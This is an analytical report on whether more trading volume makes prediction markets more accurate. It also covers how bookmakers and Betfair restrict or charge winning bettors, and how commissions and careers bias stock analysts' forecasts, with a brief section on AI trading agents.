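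Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that Clinton and Huang did adjust for the type of question. After that adjustment, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, PredictIt was still ahead, and markets with more trading were no more accurate than the rest. The last finding is the study's strongest evidence against the idea that more trading improves accuracy, though it seems to rest on the same crude measure. The researchers also found that the Harris and Trump prices failed to add up to $1 on 62 of the 65 days before the election, which left riskless profit that traders did not fully take. The national race had the most attention, and its prices often overshot and then reversed. After the June debate, for instance, Trump's price on Polymarket jumped 11 cents and lost 9 of them within four hours (Nechepurenko).

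Nechepurenko concludes from Clinton and Huang's ranking that a venue's public standing and its accuracy are systematically decoupled. Crane and Strumpf's Brier scores for the national race, where lower is better, reverse that ranking. Over the last month, Polymarket scored 0.166, Kalshi 0.185 and PredictIt 0.219, while the leading poll-based forecasts scored 0.241 to 0.252.

That reversal is also weak evidence, because it comes from one election. Trump's chances averaged 59.5% on Polymarket and 53% on PredictIt. Because Trump won, the highest price scored best. Had Harris won, the same prices would have scored roughly 0.35 and 0.28, and PredictIt would have had the better score. PredictIt and Kalshi scored similarly on the state races they both listed, with 0.193 against 0.182 in Georgia and Wisconsin and 0.119 against 0.117 in two Senate contests.

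Comparing busy and quiet questions on a single exchange is more useful. Kalshi wasn't allowed to list election contracts until a month before the vote, and traders spread their money across them very unevenly. The table compares Kalshi's Brier scores with those of FiveThirtyEight, a site that forecast elections from polls.

| Contests | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
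| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 |
| Presidency, 56 states and districts | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| 19 Senate races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

Kalshi's lead shrinks and then disappears as the amount of money in the markets falls. The district markets drew less than $10,000 each, and their prices were barely more accurate than a constant 50% forecast, which has a Brier score of 0.25. A trader who bet on FiveThirtyEight's district forecasts against Kalshi's prices would have earned 58 cents per dollar staked, before fees. Crane and Strumpf caution that these markets were only six days old and that the sample is too small to show whether low trading or an unusually bad week explains the result. They also used data that Kalshi supplied, although the Brier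 scores are based on public prices and results.

Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. The money came from areas that voted only 28% Republican, yet 60% of it backed Republican positions. People who traded once put 73% of their money on Harris and lost 56% of what they staked. The 0.2% of users with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume and earned 1.5%. Among people with more than 100 trades, neighbourhood politics had no bearing on which side the money backed. Most of the heaviest volume came from traders who held both sides of a contract and were trading on the price, and the prices they paid were fair on average.

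An unrepresentative crowd can produce accurate prices if people who trade for profit can outweigh the rest, but a cap on stakes prevents that. In PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans put 58%, a much wider split than Crane and Strumpf found among Kalshi's heavy traders. If Crane and Strumpf are right, extra trading should improve a venue's prices much more when skilled traders can bet large sums than when the venue merely signs up more people who bet a little.

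Small markets can still be accurate. Maresca, in a paper discussed below, notes that the Iowa markets came closer to the final result than 74% of 964 polls in five presidential elections. These markets limit each trader to $500, and the ones in such studies had less than 0.01% of the dollar volume of Kalshi's 2024 election markets. Hypermind (2026) reports that prices in its play-money market are about as accurate as Polymarket's and Kalshi's, though it is judging its own product.

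But traders on a small venue can look up the price on a big one. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied how news spread through nine betting platforms during the 2024 race and attributed nearly 85% of the price discovery to Polymarket and Betfair, a British betting exchange. A small venue may look accurate because its traders follow prices on a large one, which would be hard to detect by comparing scores.

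### Long shots on Kalshi

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), the most thorough study of Kalshi's prices, covers subjects from weather to the Oscars. It uses trade records from 2021 to April 2025 for contracts that stayed open for at least a day and drew at least $1,000. The data include each contract's closing price and, where possible, its price on each of the ten days before, for a total of 313,972 prices on 46,282 contracts. Events with higher prices happened more often, so the prices were informative, and the average error shrank as closing approached.

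Measured by buyers' losses, the favourite–longshot bias was much larger than on TradeSports. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. On cheap contracts, a small forecasting error causes a large percentage loss. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time is off by only 2 points but costs its buyers 40% of their stake. Takers, who accept a standing price, lost 31% on the average contract, and makers, who post offers and wait, lost 10%. The paper's explanation is that people with the most extreme beliefs tend to be takers, and that traders slightly overestimate small chances.

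Bürgi and colleagues then sorted the contracts into five equal groups by volume and fitted a line relating profit to price in each. The bias appeared in all five groups and was largest in the least traded one. Beyond that, they found no evidence that higher volume made prices more efficient.

The fitted lines suggest that more trading may make prices slightly more accurate. For a contract priced at 5 cents, they imply a true chance of about 2.8% in the least traded group and 3.5% in the most traded. The error was therefore about a third smaller in the most traded group, where average volume was about 190 times as high (roughly $281,000 versus $1,500). A straight line is a rough fit at such low prices, however. The data also end before Kalshi launched parlays, which have since added enormous volume in the price range where buyers lost the most.

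### Trading with oneself

Some trading volume reflects no information. Wash trading, which US law forbids, is buying and selling without taking a real position, usually between accounts with the same owner, to inflate the recorded volume. Polymarket's anonymous accounts make wash trading easy, while its public trade records make it possible to study.

*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to October 2025. The researchers gave each account a starting score based on how often it closed the positions it opened. Honest market makers also do this, so the researchers repeatedly averaged each account's score with the scores of the accounts it traded with. An account that deals with the general public ends up with a low score, and one that deals mainly with other accounts that habitually close their positions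 ends up near 1. The researchers counted trades between two high-scoring accounts as likely wash trades.

By this method, nearly 25% of all volume in Polymarket's history looked like wash trading. The share was 45% in sports, 17% in elections and 3% in cryptocurrency. The overall share reached almost 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. In election markets, it reached 95% in one week of March 2025.

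No record exists of which trades were fake, so these figures are estimates, and other methods give very different ones. Chaos Labs, a cryptocurrency research firm, put the share at about a third in the 2024 presidential market, according to Fortune (2024). *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) finds a median of only 0.97% across 600 markets, but it counts only the simplest patterns, such as an account trading with itself or an immediate round trip, and presents the figure as a lower bound. Innocent double counting also inflates the totals, because trades passed along by relayer addresses appear twice. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) leaves out those addresses, which removes 50–55% of the recorded volume.

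Sirolly and colleagues suggest why people would trade with themselves on Polymarket. The exchange did not check identities or charge trading fees, and users expected it to give a new cryptocurrency to active customers. Polymarket has since introduced fees, which vary by subject and price. At current rates, someone who trades a million sports contracts with themselves pays about $12,500 if the price is 50 cents and $500 if it is 99 cents. The same trades on a geopolitical question are free.

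Wash traders have little reason to move the price, so they mostly mislead people who treat volume as a sign of quality. Polymarket's home page ranks markets by their volume over the past 24 hours, which lets wash traders influence which markets visitors see. The political scientist Andy Hall sensibly advises newsrooms to check how liquid a market is before quoting it (Good Authority), but a newsroom that judges liquidity by volume could pick markets whose volume is inflated by wash trading.

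Genuine volume can also give traders a reason to cheat. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines Polymarket's short-term cryptocurrency contracts, whose volume reached $30–40 million a day by March 2026. The signs of manipulation are concentrated in the bitcoin contracts, where the most money is at stake.

### What AI agents add

Nobody appears to have measured how much of the trading on Kalshi or Polymarket comes from AI agents. The nearest figures are for automated trading in general. People who placed thousands of trades made 79% of Kalshi's election volume, and Crane and Strumpf think such people either watch the market continuously or trade by algorithm. Most of those algorithms don't need modern AI. Automated trading is old in these markets and can coexist with useful prices. Programs placed over 95% of the orders in TradeSports' daily contracts on the Dow, according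 to a 2006 study that Tetlock cites, and the prices of those contracts helped to forecast the index's volatility.

An AI agent improves a price only if its forecast contains information that the price lacks. No forecaster in the ForecastBench analysis described earlier demonstrably beat the market price it had been shown, which suggests that many agents would mostly trade on noise. Suppose the correct price is 60 cents and an agent's estimate varies by up to 5 cents in either direction. The agent buys when its estimate is 65 and sells when it is 55, and its owner pays the venue a fee each time. Better-informed traders can also profit by trading against it.

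Agents may also make the same mistakes as each other, since many run on the same few models. If *n* forecasters each have an error variance of *σ*² and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

*σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

Averaging 100 forecasts removes 99% of the error variance if the errors are independent, but only about 20% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8. A hundred agents with such correlated errors could therefore trade a hundred times as much as one agent and provide little more information.

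Agents' design may also steer them towards markets that are already busy. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, gives models search tools that filter out Polymarket markets with too little liquidity or volume. This is reasonable for testing trading skill, but agents built this way will not reach the quiet markets whose prices most need correcting.

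The best evidence that AI traders can improve prices comes from a simulation. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) had language models trade on events whose true probabilities the experimenter knew, in markets that settled in either four days or two years. Like people, the models committed less money when it would be tied up for longer. They put only 17% of their wealth into the two-year markets, against 75% in the four-day ones, and prices became less accurate. When Maresca paid interest on positions, as Kalshi and Polymarket now do, participation rose to 62% and about 83% of the loss in accuracy disappeared.

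The extra trading helped because it came from traders who had a view but had been staying out. The result may not carry over to real markets. The two-year delay distorted prices by only 0.72 percentage points in the simulation, while a study of people trading on the exchange Intrade found distortions of 4.7 to 10.9 points. Some experiments also find that language models trade more like textbook investors than people do.

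Cheap analysis may matter more to accuracy than extra volume. In the example with the 60-cent price, an analyst who spends $5,000 has to buy 50,000 contracts to break even. If an AI agent can do the same analysis for $5, it has to buy only 50. An agent could then profitably correct a House district market with $10,000 in it, which no professional would bother with. There is little evidence so far that this is happening, and it would require agents that forecast better than the market.

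### When volume helps

Volume seems to help most when a market goes from almost no trading to a moderate amount, and when skilled traders are free to bet heavily against the new money. Interest on long positions helps for a similar reason, because it brings in people who already had a view. Beyond a moderate amount of trading, the gains are small. Kalshi's most traded contracts showed most of the bias found in its least traded ones, and Tetlock found no gain from volume, nor did Clinton and Huang. Wash trades and agents that copy the price do not make prices more accurate.

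A venue's fees do not depend on whether extra trading makes its prices more accurate. Kalshi would have earned a few thousand dollars in total, at its general fee rate, on the 24 House district markets, where more money might well have improved the forecasts. It earned $18.2 million on its record football Saturday.

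## How betting venues treat customers who win

Skilled customers make a venue's prices more accurate, but bookmakers often reduce the amount that winning customers can bet, because bookmakers pay the winnings themselves. The betting exchange Betfair has charged its most successful customers extra since 2008, even though winnings at an exchange come from other customers.

### How a bookmaker sets its prices

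In American football, the usual bet is against a point spread, a handicap that gives each side a roughly even chance. The customer risks $110 to win $100. Someone who picks at random wins half the time and loses $5 per bet on average, while someone who wins 55% of the time gains $5.50. The break-even rate is 52.4%, so a customer with only a little skill can cost the bookmaker money.

According to the popular account, bookmakers avoid this problem by moving the spread until equal money sits on each side. The losers then pay the winners, and the bookmaker keeps the difference whatever the score. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, a study that *The Economic Journal* published in 2004 under another title, tested this account. For every dollar that customers stand to win, the bookmaker's expected profit is

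(2 + *v*)(*f* + *p* − 2*pf*) − 1

where *p* is the chance that a bet on the favourite wins, *f* is the share of the money on the favourite, and *v* is the commission, normally 0.1. If either *p* or *f* is 0.5, the profit is *v*/2, or $5 on a $110 bet. A bookmaker that knows its customers' tastes can do better. Suppose two-thirds of the money goes on favourites even when the spread leaves them only a 48% chance. The formula then gives $6.40, or 28% more.

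Levitt studied about 20,000 picks by 285 people who had each paid $250 to enter a contest at an online bookmaker during the 2001–02 season. In almost half of the games, at least two-thirds of the picks were on one side. Entrants picked favourites too often, and those bets won less than half the time. Levitt estimated that setting prices to exploit this preference raised bookmakers' gross profit by 20% to 30%.

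However, every contest pick counted the same, while ordinary bets vary in size, so a few large bettors outside the contest could have balanced the books. Levitt also found little sign that anyone could beat the bookmaker, but contestants made at most 85 picks each. Over 85 picks, someone who wins 55% of the time would average about 47 correct, against 42 or 43 for a coin-tosser, and luck alone often makes a bigger difference than that.

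If Levitt is right, the spread is a shaded forecast. Skilled bettors limit the shading. If favourites won less than 47.6% of these bets, anyone could make money by backing every underdog, and bookmakers seemed to have shaded the spread about as far as they could without allowing that. A bookmaker that can turn skilled bettors away has more room to shade. Whelan and Hegarty (2026) also reject the balanced-books account in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*. They find that bookmakers set odds as other firms set prices, based on how sensitive their customers are to price.

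### Restricting accounts

A bookmaker can close a skilled customer's account or lower its stake factor, the fraction of the normal maximum bet that the account may place. Britain's Gambling Commission asked large online firms for data on almost 15 million accounts active in 2024. The firms had restricted 643,779 of them, or 4.31%, for commercial reasons, according to *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin. They had lowered the stake factor on 62% of the restricted accounts and closed 52%, often doing one and then the other. Almost 60% of the accounts with a lowered stake factor could place a tenth or less of the bet the customer wanted, according to the Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*.

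About 25% of all accounts were in lifetime profit, compared with 47% of restricted accounts. These figures imply that firms restricted 7.9% of the accounts in profit and 3.1% of the rest. Profit is a crude sign of skill, though, because many people are ahead by luck, and just over half of the restricted accounts were losing money. Keen bettors face restrictions much more often. In a Racing Post survey, 31.8% of respondents had been restricted in the past year.

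Massachusetts has better evidence because its regulator looked at skill directly. It asked bookmakers for each customer's closing line value, which compares the odds the customer took with the odds when betting closed. Someone who backs a team at odds of 2.10 and sees them close at 1.95 has beaten the closing line. This measure identifies skilled customers quickly because it does not depend on whether their bets win. A customer who truly wins 55% of even-money bets needs nearly 400 bets to have a 50% chance of passing the usual 5% significance test, but one who beats the closing line on 40 of their first 50 bets already stands out.

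The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have lowered limits, while other customers were more likely to have raised ones. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs. Bookmakers had limited 0.64% of accounts, and 70% of those could bet less than a quarter of the usual maximum. Most limits stayed the same for the next six months, even if the customer's closing line value changed substantially. The 0.64% is hard to compare with Britain's 4.31%, which includes closed accounts and leaves out inactive ones.

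Bookmakers therefore have a good way of scoring forecasters, and they use it to restrict bets from the best ones. Britain's Gambling Commission lets operators do this in their own commercial interests, although it wants them to explain restrictions better and worries that the restrictions drive customers to illegal sites (SBC News, 2025).

Massachusetts became the first US state to regulate how bookmakers limit customers' bets. *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You’ll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) reported that from June 1 bookmakers would have to notify customers within 48 hours of limiting them. *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses* (Mullan, 2026) describes a staff memo alleging that Fanatics failed to notify 132 limited customers between July 29 and September 7. These allegations are not final findings.

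Notifying bettors that they have been limited does not restore their stakes. *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports that Dustin Gouker, a consultant, told the Massachusetts Gaming Commission that the best solution was to admit exchanges, prediction markets and bookmakers that accept skilled bettors. When a commissioner asked about Australia's minimum-bet rules for racing, Gouker replied that bookmakers would react to such a rule, possibly by making the product worse for casual customers (Massachusetts Gaming Commission, *Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

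### Bookmakers that accept winners

Some bookmakers take bets from anyone. Pinnacle, an international online bookmaker, has long advertised that winners are welcome. In the United States, Prime and Circa set the same maximum bets for everyone, according to InGame.

Such a bookmaker can treat a skilled customer's bet as a forecast it has paid for. Suppose the bookmaker expects to lose $5.50 on the customer's $110 bet and corrects its line in response. If the old line would have lost 1% on the next $10,000 of bets, the correction saves $100.

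Accepting customers who win works only if enough money from other bettors follows. Customers who pick at random against the spread lose about 4.5% of their stakes on average. The sportsbook Prime kept 1.78% of stakes in New Jersey in 2023, lost 1.16% in 2024, and was keeping 1.16% partway through 2025. InGame attributes these low margins to Prime accepting professionals, who are plentiful in New Jersey.

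### Why an exchange may charge winners more

Betfair matches customers with each other and takes a commission on each customer's net winnings in a market. Its Australian site lists a 5% rate for most sports.

Skilled customers can still cost an exchange money over time. Suppose a casual customer deposits £100 and bets until it is gone. If the customer loses 2p of every pound staked to commission and 3p to better-informed opponents, the £100 lasts for £2,000 of bets and the exchange earns £40. If the opponents take 8p instead of 3p, the money runs out after £1,000 of bets and the exchange earns £20.

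Winning customers can also put off other customers. Martin argues in *WTF Is Going On* that prediction markets depend on a pool of losers and that insiders scare those losers away.

Betfair's commission falls more heavily on casual customers than on consistent traders. Casual customers pay 5% of their profit on every winning market and get nothing back for the losing ones. A trader who buys and sells within each market, and almost always finishes slightly ahead, pays only 5% of a small profit.

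### The Premium Charge

In September 2008 Betfair raised the charge for its most successful customers from around 5% of profits to 20%. Cobb (2008), in *Betfair faces criticism for massive rise in charges*, reported Betfair's estimate that the new Premium Charge would affect fewer than 0.5% of customers. Betfair's rivals hoped to win over the active traders whose offers an exchange depends on.

The rule, as Betfair's Australian site gives it, applies to customers who are in profit, have bet in more than 250 markets, and have generated charges worth less than 20% of their lifetime gross profits. Betfair leaves out any single win that makes up more than half of those profits. Each week the customer pays the smaller of two shortfalls:

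- 20% of the previous week's gross profits, minus the charges generated that week;
- 20% of lifetime gross profits, minus lifetime charges.

The commission a customer generates is the average of the commission they pay and an implied commission of 3% on their losses. The implied commission gives the customer some credit for the commission other people pay when they win the customer's money.

Take a customer who wins £10,000 in some markets in a week and loses £4,000 in others:

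| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gross profit | £6,000 |
| Commission paid, 5% of £10,000 | £500 |
| Implied commission, 3% of £4,000 | £120 |
| Commission generated, the average of the two | £310 |
| 20% of gross profit | £1,200 |
| Premium Charge, £1,200 − £310 | £890 |

If the customer has made £200,000 over the life of the account and generated £15,000 in charges, the lifetime shortfall is £25,000, so the smaller figure of £890 applies. Including the ordinary commission, the customer pays £1,390, or 23% of the week's profit.

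The rule took the largest share of profits from people who rarely lost. Under the same formula, someone who made only even-money bets, each in a separate market, would owe the charge if they won more than about 55% of them. A trader with no losing markets would generate charges of 2.5% of profits, so they would owe most of the 20%.

A racing-forum user, Seagull, reported in *Andrew Blacks words regarding the new charges* that the journalist Graham Wheldon had paid £13,779 in commission over 60 weeks, the period that the original rule covered. Wheldon calculated that the new charge would have raised this to £36,834. If £36,834 was 20% of profits, Wheldon had made about £184,000 and had been paying 7.5% of it in commission.

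The same post reproduces a since-deleted blog entry by Betfair's co-founder Andrew Black, who wrote that many of the affected customers ran aggressive bots that cost Betfair millions a year. But Betfair separately charges for heavy traffic, at 0.2p for each transaction above 5,000 in an hour. A bot that makes 20,000 transactions in one hour owes £30, or nothing if it has generated at least £30 in commission that day. A charge on profits applies to successful customers even if they create little traffic.

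In July 2011 Betfair raised the top rate to 60%. Another forum user, Librettist, copied out a news report in *Betfair issue lengthy suicide note*. According to the report, the higher rates applied to customers who had lifetime profits above £250,000, had bet in more than 1,000 markets, and had generated commission below 40% of their gross profit. Betfair expected to charge 0.1% of its 3.8 million registered users, or about 3,800 people. A spokesman said their current rate did not reflect "the benefit they gain from the Betfair ecosystem". This is close to the argument that winners drain the pool, but a dominant exchange could also give this reason for charging winners more when they had nowhere better to go. One forum member predicted that winners would stay because the other exchanges had too little money in them.

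Betfair replaced the Premium Charge with an Expert Fee on January 6, 2025. According to Racing Post's *Betfair to introduce new commission system for 2025 as premium charge*, the fee depends on gross profit over the past 52 weeks. Customers who have made less than £25,000 pay nothing extra. The rate is 20% between £25,000 and £100,000 and 40% above that. *Betfair exchange switch to new commission structure for 2025* reports that Betfair collects the fee weekly and allows for losses and commission since the last payment. Betfair said half of those who had paid the old charge would pay nothing extra. Someone with Wheldon's profits, about £160,000 a year, would be in the 40% band.

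The change came after the average amount traded in Betfair's win markets on British horse races had fallen every year since 2016, although Racing Post reports that checks on customers' finances may have contributed by driving some large bettors away. Betfair's managing director said the company was working to build liquidity. That would be a good reason to charge winners less, since some of them supply the offers that others accept.

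### Which prices are more accurate

A charge on profits harms accuracy less than a cap on stakes. The analyst in the earlier example had to buy 50,000 contracts to break even. A 20% charge on trading profits would raise that to 62,500, and a 40% charge to about 83,000. The charge discourages expensive research, but an analyst who already knows the price is wrong can still profit by trading. A bookmaker that accepts only a tenth of each bet cuts the analyst's profit by 90% and loses nearly all of the information in the bet.

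*Do Bookmakers Possess Superior Skills to Bettors in Predicting Outcomes?* (Smith, Paton and Vaughan Williams, 2009) compared how well bookmakers' odds and exchange odds predicted the winners of the same British horse races. The exchange odds were more accurate where the exchange had plenty of money in the market. They were still more accurate when the researchers looked only at cases where the two prices differed significantly, in case one side was simply copying the other.

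Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2010), in *Prediction Accuracy of Different Market Structures*, studied 5,478 football matches from the top leagues of five European countries. They found that betting with bookmakers whenever their odds were longer than the exchange's gave above-average returns, and in some cases a profit.

These results fit the idea that admitting winners improves prices, but they do not prove it. Bookmakers' odds could also be worse because they are shaded to suit customers' tastes, as they were at the bookmakers Levitt studied. The football matches were played before Betfair introduced its Premium Charge, so they cannot show whether the charge made Betfair's prices worse.

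A bookmaker can also restrict winners and still have good prices if it copies them from a venue that accepts winners. Levitt noted that bookmakers offered nearly identical spreads on any given game. If every venue turned skilled bettors away, there would be no good prices to copy.

### AI agents as winning customers

Bookmakers are likely to treat an AI agent that forecasts better than the market like any other winning customer. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* quotes a DraftKings notice that attributes a limit to activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency", which fairly describes what a forecasting agent is for. An agent that reacts to news before the odds adjust will also often beat the closing line, so a bookmaker could identify it before it had won much.

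Bookmakers may themselves use AI to set customers' stake factors, which limit how much each customer can bet. In April 2025 the Massachusetts regulator asked them whether they did, and promised to keep the answers confidential. *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the regulator told its staff to survey how licensed bookmakers use AI.

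Exchanges have more use for automated traders. Betfair promotes high-frequency betting and charges only for excessive traffic. Kalshi and Polymarket use lower maker fees, rebates and the market-maker programme described earlier to favour traders who post offers, which programs can do all day. These incentives reward an agent for supplying offers, whether or not its forecasts are good.

Kalshi also has less need of a Premium Charge, because it already charges traders a fee on every trade. Someone who buys 100 contracts at 50 cents and sells them at 52 makes $2 before fees and pays about $3.50 in taker fees. Betfair's 5% commission on the same profit would be 10 cents. A trader who finds a 10-cent pricing error still keeps most of the gain on Kalshi.

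The formula does not stop winners from using up casual customers' money. On Kalshi, takers already lost 31% on the average contract, and better agents would probably make that money run out sooner. Betfair's history suggests that a dominant exchange may then charge winners more, which would be harder for an exchange that competes for winners' offers.

Levitt pointed out that skilled bettors who lack capital can sell their information to others. A forecaster whose stakes bookmakers have cut can do the same, and its buyers can bet until bookmakers limit them too. The forecaster's income then depends on persuading people to keep buying its forecasts rather than on winning bets.

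## Sell-side research: forecasts paid for by the trades they prompt

Forecasters can also give their forecasts away and earn money from what readers do next, as stockbrokers have done for decades. Brokers' analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings, target prices for shares, and advice to buy, hold or sell. The broker doesn't bill clients separately for this research but recovers the cost from commissions on their trades. If the broker is also an investment bank, fees from companies that sell shares through it help cover the cost too. The industry calls these firms the sell side, and the fund managers who read their research the buy side.

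### How free research earns commissions

*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, a 1999 study by Michaely and Womack, describes a typical morning at a US broker. About two hours before the market opens, analysts hold a conference call to discuss the companies they follow. Salespeople then phone the larger clients with any change in the analysts' opinions. Some of those clients trade, and some of the trades go through the broker that phoned.

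Large funds usually pay for research later. When a forecast prompts a trade, they place it wherever they get the best price. Every quarter, half-year or year, their managers vote on which brokers helped them most, and the trading desk uses these "broker votes" to decide which firms get its orders.

Suppose a fund pays a commission of 3 cents a share, and a broker with no analysts would do the same trade for 1 cent. On a million shares the fund pays $30,000, of which $20,000 is in effect for research. The fund's investors bear the cost, and no invoice shows the price of any report.

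The phone call produces trading income, *T*, if it prompts a trade that day. The vote also produces *T* if the client still thinks well of the analyst months later, which gives the analyst some reason to be right.

### Why "buy" pays better than "sell"

Anyone with cash can act on a "buy" recommendation, but a "sell" is useful mainly to people who already own the shares. Anyone else would have to borrow shares to sell (short selling), which costs money and which many funds are not allowed to do. If a broker has 1,000 clients, 50 of whom own a certain share, and 4% of those who can act on a recommendation do so, a "buy" produces 40 trades and a "sell" produces 2. On the Toronto Stock Exchange in 1993 and 1994, buy recommendations were associated with more trading through the analyst's broker, but sell recommendations were not.

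Rewarding accuracy as well does not remove the temptation. Let the analyst's best estimate of a company's earnings be *m* and the published forecast *m* + *b*. Each unit of optimism brings in *k* dollars of commission, and the analyst loses *c* dollars times the squared error. Shading by *b* then adds *kb* to income and *cb*² to the expected penalty, so the most profitable amount is

*b* = *k* / 2*c*.

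Doubling the penalty halves the bias but never eliminates it, because slight optimism adds almost nothing to the penalty. The same is true of the Brier score, which also squares the error.

Forecasts are still biased in a fuller model, where investors trade rationally and know how the analyst earns money. The analyst exaggerates both good and bad news, since both prompt trades, but exaggerates good news more often, so forecasts are optimistic on average. Investors in the model can work out the analyst's real estimate from the published number, so the bias misleads only people who take the number at face value. The model also implies that an analyst with more precise private information may publish less accurate forecasts. Presumably investors trade more heavily on a well-informed analyst's forecasts, which makes exaggeration more profitable.

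### What optimism and accuracy bring in

In a 2005 study of ten years of Australian data, Jackson found that a broker had a larger share of trading in a company when its analyst's recommendations were more optimistic, and also when the analyst had ranked higher in the previous year's survey of clients. Optimistic earnings forecasts, however, did not clearly bring in extra trades once Jackson controlled for the analyst's quality.

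A later study of 18 large US brokers, covering 2011 to 2015, did find an effect for earnings forecasts. It measured each broker's share of the trading in a company's stock from the day before a forecast to five days after. That share averaged 5.31%. The table gives the effect of moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of analysts covering the same company, with the commission estimated at 3 cents per share traded.

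| Change in the analyst's forecasts | Rise in the broker's share, relative to the average | Extra commission a year |
|---|---|---|
| More optimistic | 1.0% | $19,260 |
| More accurate | 1.3% | $27,002 |
| More accurate the year before | 2.1% | $42,674 |

These effects are small. A 1.0% rise takes the average share from 5.31% to about 5.36%. The effects also seem to favour honest work, since accuracy brought in more than optimism did.

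Analysts can attract trading through accuracy or optimism, but only accuracy takes effort. Analysts whose optimistic forecasts had brought in unusually heavy trading one year were more optimistic the next, while those whose accuracy had brought in trading did not become more accurate. Analysts who generated little trading were also more likely to move to a smaller or less prestigious broker the following year. Motives can't be observed, so this doesn't prove that any particular analyst shaded a forecast, but there is no obvious reason why sincere optimism would depend on the previous year's commissions.

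### What analysts' careers reward

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, studied forecasts by 12,336 analysts at 619 brokers between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they tracked analysts' moves between more and less prestigious brokers. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down.

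Controlling for accuracy, Hong and Kubik found that analysts who mostly forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy mattered less when the analyst's own employer had handled the company's share sale, and during the internet boom of 1996–2000. In one well-known case, Merrill Lynch lost Jonathan Cohen, an analyst who used valuation models and would not go along with managers' projections for technology companies. It hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow them.

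Employers may value optimistic analysts partly for what their optimism brings, such as better access to company managers, who like optimistic analysts. Analysts would then still be rewarded for shading their forecasts, but indirectly.

*What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) uses pay records from one leading bank for 1988 to 2005, covering about 34 analysts a year. Analysts whom fund managers voted onto the "All-Star" list of the magazine *Institutional Investor* earned 61% more than comparable colleagues. Each million dollars of underwriting fees from companies an analyst covered was associated with 7% more pay. The accuracy of analysts' earnings forecasts made no detectable difference to their pay.

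Accuracy did affect who kept the job, as the bank's inaccurate analysts were more likely to move to lower-status banks or disappear from the database. The bank in effect set a minimum standard of accuracy and then paid for other things. The All-Star premium disappeared once Groysberg and his co-authors accounted for the fund managers' votes, which closely resemble the broker votes that allocate commissions. Data from a second prestigious bank gave similar results, though the researchers warn against applying them to small brokers.

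Median pay at the first bank rose from $397,675 in 1994 to $1,148,435 in 2001 and fell to $647,500 in 2005, all in 2005 dollars. Bonuses drove the swings, and the bonus pool grew when markets were busy. The $19,260 a year that optimism brings in looks like a weak temptation compared with that pay, especially since it goes to the broker first. Moving to a better employer is worth far more to an analyst, so career prospects probably pass the incentive for optimism on to analysts more effectively than commissions do.

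### Whether investment banking was the main culprit

Most public anger about biased research in the early 2000s was directed at investment banking. A company going public hires a bank, called the lead underwriter, to manage the sale of its shares, and expects the bank's analyst to cover the shares afterwards. In surveys from the 1990s, about 75% of executives said the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in the choice. The bank's income from the company is *J*, payment from the party being judged.

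Michaely and Womack studied 391 US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Regulators made underwriters wait 25 days before commenting on the shares. In the month after that quiet period, lead underwriters' analysts issued 50% more buy recommendations than analysts at other firms. The researchers counted 214 buy recommendations over the first year and compared the shares' returns with those of companies of similar size.

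| Average return above similar companies | 112 "buys" by the lead underwriter | 102 "buys" by other firms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to 12 months later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, when the client most needed help. Investors may have discounted their advice slightly at first, but the difference in three-day returns was not statistically significant. After a year, the gap was 18.4 percentage points and statistically significant.

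At 12 of 14 major brokers, recommendations of other banks' clients did better than recommendations of the broker's own, so the underwriters' analysts were not simply worse. A more charitable explanation is that companies choose the bank whose analyst likes them best, and that months of work on the sale convince the analyst of the company's merits. But some banks did apply pressure. A Morgan Stanley memo, reported in 1992, set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". Of 360 recommendations of all kinds in the sample, three were "sells", and none of those came from an underwriter.

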